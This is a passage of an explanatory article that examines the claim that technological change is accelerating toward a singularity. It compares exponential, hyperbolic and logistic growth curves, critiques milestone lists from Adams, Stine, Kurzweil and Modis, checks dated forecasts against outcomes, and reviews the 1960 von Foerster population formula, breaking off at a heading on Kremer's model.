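# Accelerating technological change and the claim that human life will become unrecognisable

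## The thesis and the growth curves it relies on

Accelerating change is the idea that technology transforms human life faster in each period than in the one before. In its strongest form, it is also a forecast that change will keep accelerating until, within the lifetimes of many people now alive, it is so fast that nobody beforehand could predict or recognise the life that follows.

Versions of the idea are at least seventy years old. In 1952 the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein drew a "curve of human achievement" with four lines showing where it might run next, according to the short history in Broderick (2012). The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that his colleague John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" to describe technical progress. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism he called an intelligence explosion, in which a machine cleverer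 than any person could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge connected the word to the mechanism in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993). He used "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which he thought our present models of the world would stop working.

### Broderick's Spike and Vinge's singularity

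The Australian writer Damien Broderick (1944–2025) found "technological Singularity" a mouthful and called the same upheaval the Spike. He published a book of that name in 1997 and a revised edition in 2001. Its opening chapter, which the bookseller ValoreBooks reproduces, explains the name with a graph of a quantity that doubles at regular intervals. After ten doublings the quantity is about a thousand times larger, and growing from 1,000 to 2,000 takes no longer than growing from 1 to 2. Broderick writes that human progress followed such a curve, rising slowly for tens of thousands of years and faster in recent centuries, and that it "roars straight up" some time between 2030 and 2100.

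Broderick put the claim more strongly in "Tearing Toward the Spike", a talk he gave in Perth in 2000. He expected the rate of change to approach an asymptote, a date at which its curve becomes vertical. He built this curve from many overlapping S-curves, in which each technology takes off, slows and levels out, and the next one takes over. He expected everything that now seems self-evident to be in question by 2030, or 2050 at the latest. Eckersley (2001), in *The end of the world (as we know it)*, a newspaper reply by a researcher on progress and well-being, reports that the endings Broderick had in mind ranged from human obsolescence to a race of superbeings who hardly ever die.

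Vinge told Broderick that he did not "necessarily see any vertical asymptotes", and his explanations of the word "singularity" are consistent with this. In slides for a 2005 conference, Vinge (2005) gave two analogies. A singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity property fails, and nothing there has to become infinite. (The graph of |x| has a sharp corner at zero, where its value is finite.) A singularity in physics is a place where the rules change profoundly. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) had reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for a few more years, and progress after that would be harder to understand than any past advance. The first claim requires computing power to keep improving, and Vinge assumed that it would improve exponentially for some decades, but neither claim requires a vertical asymptote.

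The thesis relies on at least two kinds of growth curve, which have different consequences. Broderick's opening chapter describes a plain exponential, while his talk describes an asymptote.

### Five growth curves

In the formulas below, x is whatever is growing, t is time, x₀ is the value at the start and e is about 2.718.

- Linear growth, x = x₀ + kt, adds the same amount every year. As a percentage of the total, each addition is smaller than the last.
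- Exponential growth, x = x₀·e^(gt), adds the same percentage every year. The doubling time is always 0.69/g, which comes to 69 years at 1% a year and 35 years at 2%.
- Doubly exponential growth, x = x₀·exp[(g/a)(e^(at) − 1)], has a percentage rate that itself grows exponentially, from g at the start to g·e^(at) at time t. Its doublings come faster and faster, yet the value is finite at every date.
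- Hyperbolic growth, x = C/(T − t), has a doubling time that shrinks to nothing. At date T the formula divides by zero. That date is its vertical asymptote, or mathematical singularity.
- Logistic growth, x = K/(1 + A·e^(−rt)), starts out almost exponentially, slows down and flattens under a ceiling K. This is the S-curve. The turning point, where growth is fastest, lies at half the ceiling.

The hyperbola x = 100/(100 − t), with t in years, starts at 1. It reaches 2 after 50 years, 4 after another 25, and 8 after another 12.5. Each doubling takes half the time still left, so infinitely many doublings fit inside a century (50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 100). The value is 100 at year 99, 1,000 at year 99.9, and undefined at year 100. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, an essay on world economic growth, shows the same property in a chart of doubling times, since a hyperbola reaches infinity where its doubling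 time reaches zero.

In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 collection of replies to Vinge, the economist Robin Hanson describes how such a curve could arise. An engineer redesigns itself to be 1% smarter, and the task of adding the next 1% stays equally hard, so each round takes about 1% less time than the last. If the first round takes a month, infinitely many rounds take 101 months in total. (Hanson doubts that the task would stay equally hard, since people usually make the easiest improvements first.) Much weaker feedback can also produce such a curve. Suppose growth follows dx/dt = a·x^(1+ε), where ε measures how strongly the growth rate rises with the level. Starting from x = 1, x reaches infinity at time 1/(aε) for any positive ε. With a = 0.01, that is 100 years for ε = 1 and 1,000 years for ε = 0.1. If ε = 0, growth is exponential and x stays finite at every date. Sandberg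 (2009), a review of singularity models, finds that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

Popular accounts often blur the distinction between exponential and faster-than-exponential growth. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) derives the word "singularity" from the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity, and then describes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns as an exponential trend, although exponential functions have no such point.

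These curves look the same early on. The table shows all five starting at x = 1 and growing by 1% in the first year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10, and the growth rate of the doubly exponential curve itself grows by 1% a year.

| Year | Linear | Logistic | Exponential | Doubly exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
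| 20 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 75 | 1.75 | 2.04 | 2.12 | 3.06 | 4.00 |
| 99 | 1.99 | 2.50 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
| 300 | 4.00 | 7.57 | 20.1 | 194 million | no value |

After twenty years, all the curves lie within 5% of one another. After fifty, the S-curve, which has a ceiling, still differs from the exponential by less than 2%, so a historical series with errors of a few percent would fit either. The usual way to tell the curves apart is to plot the logarithm of the quantity. The exponential then becomes a straight line, the two faster curves bend upward and the S-curve bends downward, but the bends take time to show.

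In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Broderick (2001) asks whether futurists' exponential curves are artefacts, and answers that the exponential is simply the next curve anyone tries after a straight line. He calls extending a curve into the future "nothing but guesswork and faith". On his own scale of bogosity, where the flat earth scores 10 and evolution 0, he gives the rising curve of science toward superintelligence a provisional 5.

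### Whether S-curves add up to an asymptote

Believers in the Spike accept that single technologies level off. According to Broderick, Vinge told an audience in 1995 that a thriving technology is usually "a superposition of saturating curves", with one taking over as another falls away. Broderick gave the same picture in 2012, describing logistic curves that come faster and faster, each replacing the last. The combined growth depends on how the curves are spaced.

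Suppose that the level of technology starts at 1 and each new technology doubles it before saturating. If each technology takes 50 years, the level grows exponentially. If the first takes 50 years, the second 25, the third 12.5 and so on by halves, the level follows 100/(100 − t), which has an asymptote in year 100. If the times are instead 50 divided by one, two, three, four and so on, they still shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit, so the level never becomes infinite. Growth is then roughly doubly exponential, and the level in year 100 is between 8 and 16. If each technology takes twice as long as the one before, the level grows in a straight line.

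Overlapping S-curves can therefore produce anything from linear growth to growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. For growth to become infinite, the intervals must shrink so fast that even an endless series of them has a finite sum. Halving each time is fast enough, and so is dividing 50 years by one, four, nine, sixteen and so on, which gives a total of about 82 years. The hyperbolic and doubly exponential cases share their first two intervals, 50 and 25 years, and first differ at the third, so a short run of past technologies can do little to distinguish them.

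The S-curves also have to measure the same thing. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* recalls that futurists first plotted population, which for a time followed a hyperbolic "law", then energy use, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed. They moved on from population and energy use as growth in each slowed, and from space to computers before the space curve had time to slow. He suspects that people watch most closely whatever is about to peak. Population and processor speed are measured in different units, so stacking their S-curves shows changes in what interested futurists rather than a single curve of progress. The overlap argument works best within one measure, such as computation per dollar.

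Broderick's argument did not depend on an asymptote. In *Spike or Swell*, an email discussion two years before the Perth talk, Broderick (1998) called "spike" a quick, media-friendly synonym for Vinge's term. The key postulate, he wrote, is just that exponential change creates a horizon past which we cannot see or usefully speculate. He did not expect the rupture to happen overnight or even within a year, and he thought the horizon would recede as we approached it. In *That swell spike*, Broderick (2001) said he was agnostic about the shape, because he did not know what delays "the balkiness of the world" would impose. He thought that what feels like a swell from inside would still look like a spike on any chart covering much more than a century.

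He is right about the chart. At 2% growth a year, half of the total rise to date happened in the last 35 years. Those years fill a third of the width of a one-century chart, where the rise looks like a hill, but less than a hundredth of the width of a 5,000-year chart, where it looks like a cliff. A chart of the same exponential drawn in any other year, past or future, would show the same cliff, so the cliff does not mark a special date.

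The horizon has a similar difficulty. If people can foresee the world up to three doublings ahead, then under exponential growth the horizon stays the same number of years away, so nobody ever reaches it. On the hyperbola 100/(100 − t), three doublings lie 87.5 years away at the start, about 44 years away in year 50 and less than one year away in year 99. The horizon gets closer only if growth is faster than exponential. Broderick's receding horizon fits the curve in his opening chapter, but the looming wall he also describes needs one of the steeper curves.

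Daniel Clemmensen, a systems expert whom Broderick quotes at length, took a middle position. He thought that a self-improving combination of people, software and the internet would turn exponential growth into "hyper-exponential" growth. He denied that this would be a mathematical singularity, but he expected progress so fast that the difference would not matter in practice. He also thought that most of the needed change would come in the last year before the event, so nobody could sensibly predict the date ten years ahead, though he had himself named 2006. Whether most of the change comes in the last year depends on the growth rate. With a doubling every eighteen months, the final year contributes 37% of the total, and it contributes more than half only if the doubling time is under twelve months.

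### The argument in six premises

Broderick did not number his steps, but his argument has six.

1. Technological change has accelerated through history.
2. Something will keep it accelerating.
3. The curve becomes vertical, or steep enough that the difference has no practical effect.
4. Nobody can foresee what follows.
5. Human life becomes unrecognisable.
6. All this puts human identity and human survival in question.

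People who argue about the singularity often accept or reject verticality, superintelligence and unpredictability together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained of this in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, where he separated the three. He asked whether there would have been a singularity if the first two came true and the third did not. He thought the question was purely verbal but worth settling, so that people would stop talking past one another.

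Premise (1) can hold while (2) fails, because growth per year also rises in the lower half of an S-curve. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected that a simple "resistive term" makes any singularity non-singular, and that there always is one, since nothing works perfectly. Growth could also end in a crash. Eckersley compares Broderick's Spike with one foreseen by the writer Reg Morrison, in which the human population grows exponentially, overshoots what the planet can support and crashes at about the same time as Broderick's Spike. Eckersley considers both real possibilities but disputes that either is inevitable.

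Change might also have been steady, or even slowing, for a century, and machines that do research might start to speed it up next year. Premise (2) would then need rewording, since "keep" assumes that change is already accelerating, but premises (3) to (6) would be unaffected. Vinge's version is of this type because it relies on a cause that has not operated before.

Premise (2) can also hold for the wrong quantity. In his slides on what happens if the singularity does not come, Vinge himself suggested that the best achievable software might improve only with the logarithm of the hardware it runs on. Because the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, hardware could then double every two years for a century while what people can do with it grew by the same amount every two years. Premise (3) would fail even though computing power had kept growing exponentially.

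Whether (3) follows from (2) is a separate question, as the doubly exponential curve shows. Max More, another contributor to the 1998 collection, accepted that superintelligence would speed up progress impressively, but wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity". He expected experiments, institutions and the need for other people's cooperation to keep the curve well short of vertical.

A surge might be enough to make (4) true. Vinge allows for a "soft takeoff", which takes years and has a beginning and end that people could argue about, and a "hard" one, which might be over in less than 100 hours. He calls both the singularity because in either case something smarter than us makes the changes. Bostrom took the opposite combination seriously, with (3) true and (4) false, since the makers of a superintelligence might give it values from which an outsider could work out a good deal.

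(5) is also independent of (4). Bostrom thought we might know in the abstract what posthumans (beings with capacities far beyond the present human range) would build, and still have no idea what it would be like to live among them. Life would then be foreseeable but unrecognisable. Conversely, history has many wars and elections that nobody predicted correctly and that left daily life much as it was.

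Premise (6) combines two questions that can have different answers, whether we will survive and whether we will still be us. In *The Spike*, Broderick expects people after the singularity to be effectively immortal, either with repaired bodies or with minds copied into machines. His publisher's summary calls this a leap of evolution. Such people might thrive without being us. We could also die out unchanged, even without a singularity. In his reading list for 2005, Vinge recommends the astronomer Martin Rees's *Our Final Hour* for its account of the many terrible things that could happen without one.

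## Milestone lists, technology trends and the dates forecast from them

The oldest way to argue for premise (1), that technological change has accelerated through history, is to list inventions or records with their dates and draw a curve through them. Several people who did this also used the curve to forecast a future date. Many of those dates have passed, so those forecasts can be checked.

### Henry Adams's doublings and square roots

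The American historian Henry Adams used coal to measure progress. Standard Ebooks' *A Law of Acceleration* reproduces the chapter, dated 1904, in which he estimates that the useful power the world got from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked the rate against steamships. In 1905 a traveller could hire 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean, and halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. He had no such figures for earlier centuries, so he suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth, said the choice mattered little, and extended a uniform rate back to 1400 for statisticians to correct.

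Adams wrote that at this rate every American alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power". He added that the human mind had kept up so far but "would need to jump". Ten doublings in a century would be a thousandfold increase, but world energy use grew roughly tenfold between 1900 and 2000, and more efficient engines do not come close to making up the difference.

Adams tried again in an essay dated 1 January 1909, which his brother Brooks published posthumously in Adams (1919), *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. Adams borrowed the idea of phases from physical chemistry, where ice, water and steam are phases of one substance, and divided the history of thought into a Religious Phase, a Mechanical Phase from 1600 to 1900, an Electric Phase and an Ethereal Phase. His rule was that each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous one's. The Mechanical Phase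 lasted 300 years, so the Electric Phase would last about 17.5 by his rounding and end in 1917. The Ethereal Phase would last about four years and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. Running the rule backwards, he got 90,000 years for the Religious Phase.

Adams also allowed that the Mechanical Phase might last another hundred years. It would then have run for 400 years, followed by an Electric Phase of 20 years and an Ethereal Phase of about four and a half, so the series would end in 2024 or 2025. He wrote "about 2025", so his arithmetic is right for both dates.

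The rule does not work, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. In months, the Mechanical Phase lasted 3,600, the next phase would last 60 and the one after that fewer than eight, so the series ends in 1905. In decades, the same calculation ends in 1978. The rule also gives no reason to stop at the Ethereal Phase. In years, further square roots approach one, so thought would enter a new phase about once a year for ever. Adams held the formula loosely. He wrote in 1904 that any other would do as well, and in 1909 he told physicists to try another if this one failed to fit the facts.

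### Trend curves from von Neumann to Stine

In a 1958 tribute to von Neumann, Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. Von Neumann thought it gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The passage contains no data and no date for the singularity, but it shows that an outstanding mathematician found the acceleration obvious in the 1950s.

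Heinlein's 1952 chart had a single rising curve meant to cover power use, travel speed, numbers of scientists and much else. He continued it in four ways. The first line went flat at once, the second flattened gradually, the third kept the slope the curve had reached and the fourth kept getting steeper. Heinlein thought that common sense favoured the first line and daring people the third, but that the fourth was correct, because he saw no reason for the curve to flatten. The "achievement" the curve combines has no unit, however, so nobody can measure which of his lines history has followed.

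A 1961 essay by the rocket engineer and science fiction writer G. Harry Stine, excerpted as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, traces the highest speed people had reached: 10 miles per hour running, 30 on a horse, about 40 by ship in 1800, 128 by train in 1905, and 200 by aeroplane in the 1920s. Aeroplanes passed the speed of sound in 1947 and doubled it a few years later. Each kind of vehicle improved steeply and then levelled off, and a new kind overtook it. These are the overlapping S-curves that Broderick and Vinge later described. According to Stine, officers at the US Air Force's research office drew this curve in 1953 and predicted from it that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957, which is when Sputnik flew.

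Encouraged by this, he extended the curve until it was vertical. It already bent upward on a logarithmic scale for speed, which meant that speed was rising faster than exponentially. He concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", possibly sooner. He had no idea how they would do so, but he took the curve as a sign that someone was about to make a major discovery.

Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth at about 17,500 miles per hour in 1961, the year the essay appeared, and the crew of Apollo 10 reached about 24,800 in 1969. No crew since then has gone appreciably faster. The uncrewed Parker Solar Probe reached about 430,000 miles per hour in 2024 by falling towards the Sun, but that is still less than a thousandth of the speed of light. The rocket's S-curve levelled off, as the ship's and the train's had, and no faster vehicle has replaced it. New vehicles had kept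 arriving up to 1961, but this was no guarantee that another would follow.

Stine thought that the curves for all such trends would become vertical before 2000. He forecast that by 1970 a computer might have as many circuits as the human brain, which he put at four billion, and that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun gives off. He also expected anyone born after 2000 to live for ever, barring accidents.

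In *STINE*, a passage from *The Spike* that he posted to a mailing list, Broderick (1997) calls these curves "totally bogus" because they join several unrelated histories. He points out that athletes also break records regularly, but no runner will ever cover a mile in a tenth of a second. Stine stood by the forecasts when Broderick (1996) asked him about them, replying that science fiction was still too conservative.

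The same passage quotes other dated forecasts. In 1973 the futurist FM-2030 correctly predicted faxes, satellite phones and something like the internet. He also expected hypersonic planes in the late 1980s and a dramatic postponement of ageing by 1985. In 1996 a team at British Telecommunications forecast self-programming computers as early as 2005, AI that emulated the human brain by 2016 and an average Western lifespan of a hundred years by 2020. Broderick considered the company's projections modest. These forecasters did best on communications and worst on transport, energy and lifespan. Their results on computing were in between, with some of the advances they expected arriving ten or more years late.

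### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which he stated in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and expanded in a 2001 essay, is meant to explain why progress continues when single technologies level off. He argues that an evolutionary process uses the products of one stage to make the next, as engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's chips, so each stage arrives sooner. When a technology nears its limit, people have a growing incentive to replace it, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. Success also attracts money and effort, which raises the growth rate itself and makes growth doubly exponential.

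From this he concluded that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure follows if the rate doubles every decade and each decade counts at the rate reached by its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) is 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. Both totals follow from the assumed doubling, so neither is evidence for it.

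The speed record is a counterexample to the step about replacement. Demand for faster travel did not produce a successor to the chemical rocket, or even keep supersonic airliners in service. Kurzweil makes his firmest claims about information technology, where new technologies have kept replacing old ones. As evidence that the law holds across all of history, he offers a different chart in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

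Each point on that chart represents an event, such as the origin of life, the first stone tools or the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one on the list. Both scales are logarithmic. The origin of life, which happened billions of years ago and was followed by a very long gap, is in one corner, and the computer is in the opposite corner. The points in between lie close to a straight diagonal line.

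A diagonal line on this chart means that the gap between an event and the next is always the same fraction of the first event's age. If the fraction is a half, an event 1,000 years ago is followed by others 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on. This is hyperbolic growth with its vertical asymptote in the present. Taken literally, the chart therefore contradicts the doubly exponential growth that Kurzweil's law describes and places the singularity in the year he drew the chart, though he denies that there will be a literal asymptote. His date of 2045 comes from trends in computing power.

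### Modis's 28 milestones and two ways to continue them

Kurzweil took part of his data from the physicist Theodore Modis, who drew the opposite conclusion from it. Modis began with 20 milestones that he and his colleagues had thought up, and critics objected that the choice might be biased. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) uses thirteen lists, one of them his own. The others include lists from the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. Modis grouped the 302 dates in these lists into clusters to get 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, dated 1995.

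He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important. The complexity a milestone adds is therefore inversely proportional to the gap after it, so his measure of complexity contains no information beyond the dates. He plotted this measure against the milestone's number in the sequence and fitted two curves, an exponential and the bell-shaped derivative of a logistic.

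The exponential curve implies that each gap is a little under half as long as the last. After 1995 the gaps would be 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on, adding up to about 25 years. Modis calls this growth exponential because he counts in milestones. In calendar time it is hyperbolic, with an asymptote around 2021. His logistic peaks around 1990, and from then on the gaps lengthen. Modis (2024), *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, sets out the dates:

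| Milestone | Date from the logistic fit | Date from the exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

In 2002 Modis preferred the logistic curve, giving it a "confidence level" of 70% against 30% for the exponential. These figures come from a standard test of fit, and each is the chance of seeing deviations at least as large as the actual ones if that curve were correct, not the probability that the curve is correct. Both curves pass by the usual standard. They are almost the same until the most recent point, which the exponential overshoots. The data are also weakest there, because only Sagan's list and Modis's own covered the twentieth century, Sagan's calendar format distorted its recent dates, and Modis had to assign arbitrary error bars to the last hundred years.

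Later events were a better test. Modis (2012) pointed out that if the exponential pattern held, 2025 alone would bring more milestones than the whole twentieth century, and that some were already overdue. Modis's update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* found that none of the three milestones due by 2018 had occurred. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, 28 years after the previous one in 1995. The exponential fit had predicted a gap of 13 years and the logistic fit 38, so the logistic came closer. On his dates, the exponential fit has clearly failed. But 28 years is also the shortest gap on his list, which weakens the claim that the pace peaked in 1990.

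Modis reran the analysis on human history alone, with 14 milestones from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to AI. The fit puts the peak of complexity at about the present and the next milestones in 2050–2052 and 2085–2092. Since he calculates a milestone's complexity from the gap after it, he cannot yet know AI's, and the claim that complexity is at its peak depends on when the next milestone arrives. If one of comparable importance arrived in 2035, AI's complexity would be far greater than that of any earlier milestone and the bell shape would disappear.

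In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) bases his expectation of a bell shape on an analogy from physics. When cream mixes into coffee, disorder increases throughout, but the pattern is most complicated halfway, when it is full of swirls. He suggests that society may be near the same halfway point, but leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse. The analogy is weak because a society that keeps taking in energy from outside need not end up uniform, as a cup of coffee left to itself must.

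*Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that Modis's sequence could be the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list, from the origin of life to the information revolution. He found that each phase lasted a little over a third as long as the one before, so the series converges early in this century. In 2018 Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run social change, fitted a hyperbola to Panov's dates and another to the list in Kurzweil's book. The asymptotes fell in 2027 and 2029 respectively, close to 13 November 2026, when a 1960 paper had calculated that the human population would become infinite.

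Korotayev reads the asymptote in those years as a turning point after which development slows down, rather than a time of infinitely fast change. Although he uses a hyperbola, his conclusion is close to Modis's. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) also describes an earlier, opposite pattern, in which the development of the universe slowed for several billion years.

### How far the method produces its own result

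One problem with Kurzweil's chart is that its design can make milestones appear to fit a straight line closely. It plots the gap between each event and the next against the event's age, with both on logarithmic scales. The gap cannot be longer than the age, because the next event has already happened. If the gap is also at least a tenth of the age, the point lies within one power of ten of the diagonal, which looks like a close fit on a chart covering nine or ten powers of ten. In Modis's table of 14 milestones, with ages measured from the year 2000, each of the first twelve gaps is between 44% and 90% of the event's age.

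Evenly spaced events would appear on the chart as a flat line. But a compiler who has room for 25 events and wants to include both the origin of life and the internet cannot space them evenly. The list has to leave out nearly everything that happened between the first fish and the first humans, and include several events from the last century. The chart's sloping straight line is mostly a result of that selection.

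People also remember recent events in detail and forget distant ones, which by itself could make the milestones crowd together towards the present. An observer in any century would see the same crowding. Modis raised this objection to his own work in 2012. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed and whether anyone in a thousand years will know what Facebook or the internet was.

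His own dates provide a test of this. If an observer at each milestone assumes that the gaps between milestones will keep shrinking by the same factor as they just did, the observer can calculate when they will reach zero. The calculation gives 1928 if made in 1800, 1961 if made in 1903, and 1986 if made in 1949. In 1995 it gives no date, because the last two gaps were both 46 years. In 2023 it gives 2067. The first three predicted singularities were 128, 58 and 37 years away when calculated, and all three dates have passed.

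The grouping of events also matters. Modis's eleventh milestone, dated 1903, combines electricity, the telephone, radio, the car and the aeroplane. If electric light and the telephone had their own milestone around 1880, the gap before the 1903 milestone would be 23 years. That is shorter than any gap since, so the list would no longer show acceleration over the past century.

Defenders of the lists reply that the pattern does not depend on one person's choices. Kurzweil pooled fifteen lists and Modis thirteen, most of them from people with no interest in a singularity, and Panov worked separately. Pooling deals with personal quirks, but it cannot remove a bias that all the compilers share, and all of them were looking back from the late twentieth century or later. The lists are also not fully independent, because an encyclopaedia and a museum take their dates from the same scientific literature.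 For the 2025 version, Modis added a list from ChatGPT, which was trained on that literature too. He also emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates, but the published contributions came from two laureates and two other scientists, who saw his list first and suggested one or two additions each.

His better answer to the point about memory is that the shape of his curve depends almost entirely on the six milestones since the Renaissance, and historians are unlikely to have forgotten anything major from the past 500 years. This is fair, but it leaves only five gaps: 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The gaps shorten markedly between 1500 and 1900, but after 1900 the trend depends on whether AI counts as a milestone and on how one groups the inventions of the electrical age. Five gaps are too few to show whether the curve is exponential, hyperbolic or logistic, and the earlier milestones do not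 help because historians may well have forgotten others from those periods. A better test needs a quantity that people can estimate in the same units for every century, such as population or economic output.

### Dated forecasts and how they stand

The forecasts below differ in method. Adams, Stine, Modis and Korotayev extended a curve. Vinge relied on his judgement about computer hardware and software, writing in a 1993 essay that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil expects a machine to match human intelligence by 2029 and places the singularity in 2045. In a 1983 book, the astronomer Gerald Hawkins listed five "mindsteps" in human thought, including the invention of imagery, mathematics and printing, and used the shrinking intervals between them to forecast later ones.

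| Forecast | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Adams, 1904: every American controls unlimited power by 2000 | Missed |
| Adams, 1909: thought reaches its limit in 1921, or about 2025 | Both dates have passed, and science has not stopped |
| Stine, 1961: a computer with four billion circuits by 1970 | Missed by decades, though single chips now have more |
| Stine, 1961: the Sun's output at one person's command by 1981, near-infinite speed by 1982 | Missed |
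| Stine, 1961: people born after 2000 live for ever, barring accidents | The oldest are 25, and no treatment stops ageing |
| FM-2030, 1973: ageing dramatically postponed by 1985 | Missed |
| Hawkins, 1983: mindsteps in 2021, 2045 and 2051, with a limit in 2053 | No agreed event in 2021; the rest are open |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open, with four years left |
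| British Telecommunications, 1996: brain-emulating AI by 2016, average Western lifespan of 100 by 2020 | Both missed; Western life expectancy is about 80 |
| Clemmensen, 1990s: singularity in 2006 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029 | Open; AI outdoes specialists at many intellectual tasks and still fails at others |
| Kurzweil, 2005: singularity in 2045 | Open |
| Modis, 2002, exponential fit: five milestones between 2009 and 2021 | Missed |
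| Modis, 2002, logistic fit: next milestone in about 2033 | If AI in 2023 counts, the milestone came ten years before the forecast date; he now expects the following one in 2050–2052 |
| Korotayev, 2018: turning point in about 2027 or 2029 | Open |

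## The long record of population and economic output

Population is easier to estimate over long periods than world economic output, but output is closer to what most people mean by progress. Researchers have fitted faster-than-exponential curves to both, and several of these curves reach infinity this century, one of them on 13 November 2026.

### The 1960 doomsday formula

That date comes from a 1960 *Science* paper by Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle. The three argued that people differ because they communicate and cooperate, so a large population might cope with hazards better than a small one. They therefore let the growth rate per person rise with the population, N. If the two are proportional,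 then dN/dt = aN², whose solution is the hyperbola N = 1/[a(T − t)].

They collected 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years and looked for the scale, the exponent and the final date T that fitted them best. The result, with t as the calendar year, was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical error was about 7%, and the exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola. The date has a margin of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster and his co-authors were partly joking when they gave it as 13 November 2026, which is 0.87 of the way through the year, a Friday and von Foerster's birthday.

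| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

The formula underestimated world population for more than thirty years. Mathematicians and demographers had written to *Science* calling the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), but official projections in the 1960s and 1970s were less accurate than the formula. Population was still ahead of the formula's prediction in 1987, when Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", an article listed in his *Papers on World Population*. It fell behind only around 1993.

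The actual growth rate had begun to fall long before that. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which comes to 1.5% a year in 1960, 1.9% in 1975 and 14% in 2020. The actual rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* (2026), and dropped below the formula's in the mid-1970s. By then the population was so far above the formula's total that it took nearly twenty more years to fall below it, so anyone who checked only the totals would have thought the theory was still working.

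By 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people. For the day before, the formula gives 62 trillion, or about two square metres of land per person. Even if the margin of error is used to move the singularity to 2032, the formula would require about 33 billion people now.

The fit failed because the growth of the previous two centuries came mostly from falling death rates. Better sanitation, nutrition and knowledge of germs kept more children alive, but death rates can fall only so far, and families have fewer children once most of them survive. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says of von Foerster, "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." The 1960 paper proposed holding population steady by cutting the average family to a little over two children. Women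 now have 2.2 children on average, down from five in 1960, according to Hart's *News just in* (2026). Governments in China and India used coercion to reduce births, but the demographer Dean Spears thinks births would have fallen without it.

The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the episode in *Science* in October 2026. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports his conclusion that the mathematics was sound and that the authors' mistake was to treat the demographic conditions of their own time as permanent. He adds that an observer in 200 BC who extended the trends of the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. He ends with a mock doomsday of his own, in which the whole world shrinks by 0.77% a year, as Japan does now, and is empty by May 3108. (A constant loss of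 0.77% would in fact leave about two million people alive then.)

### Kremer's model of people and ideas

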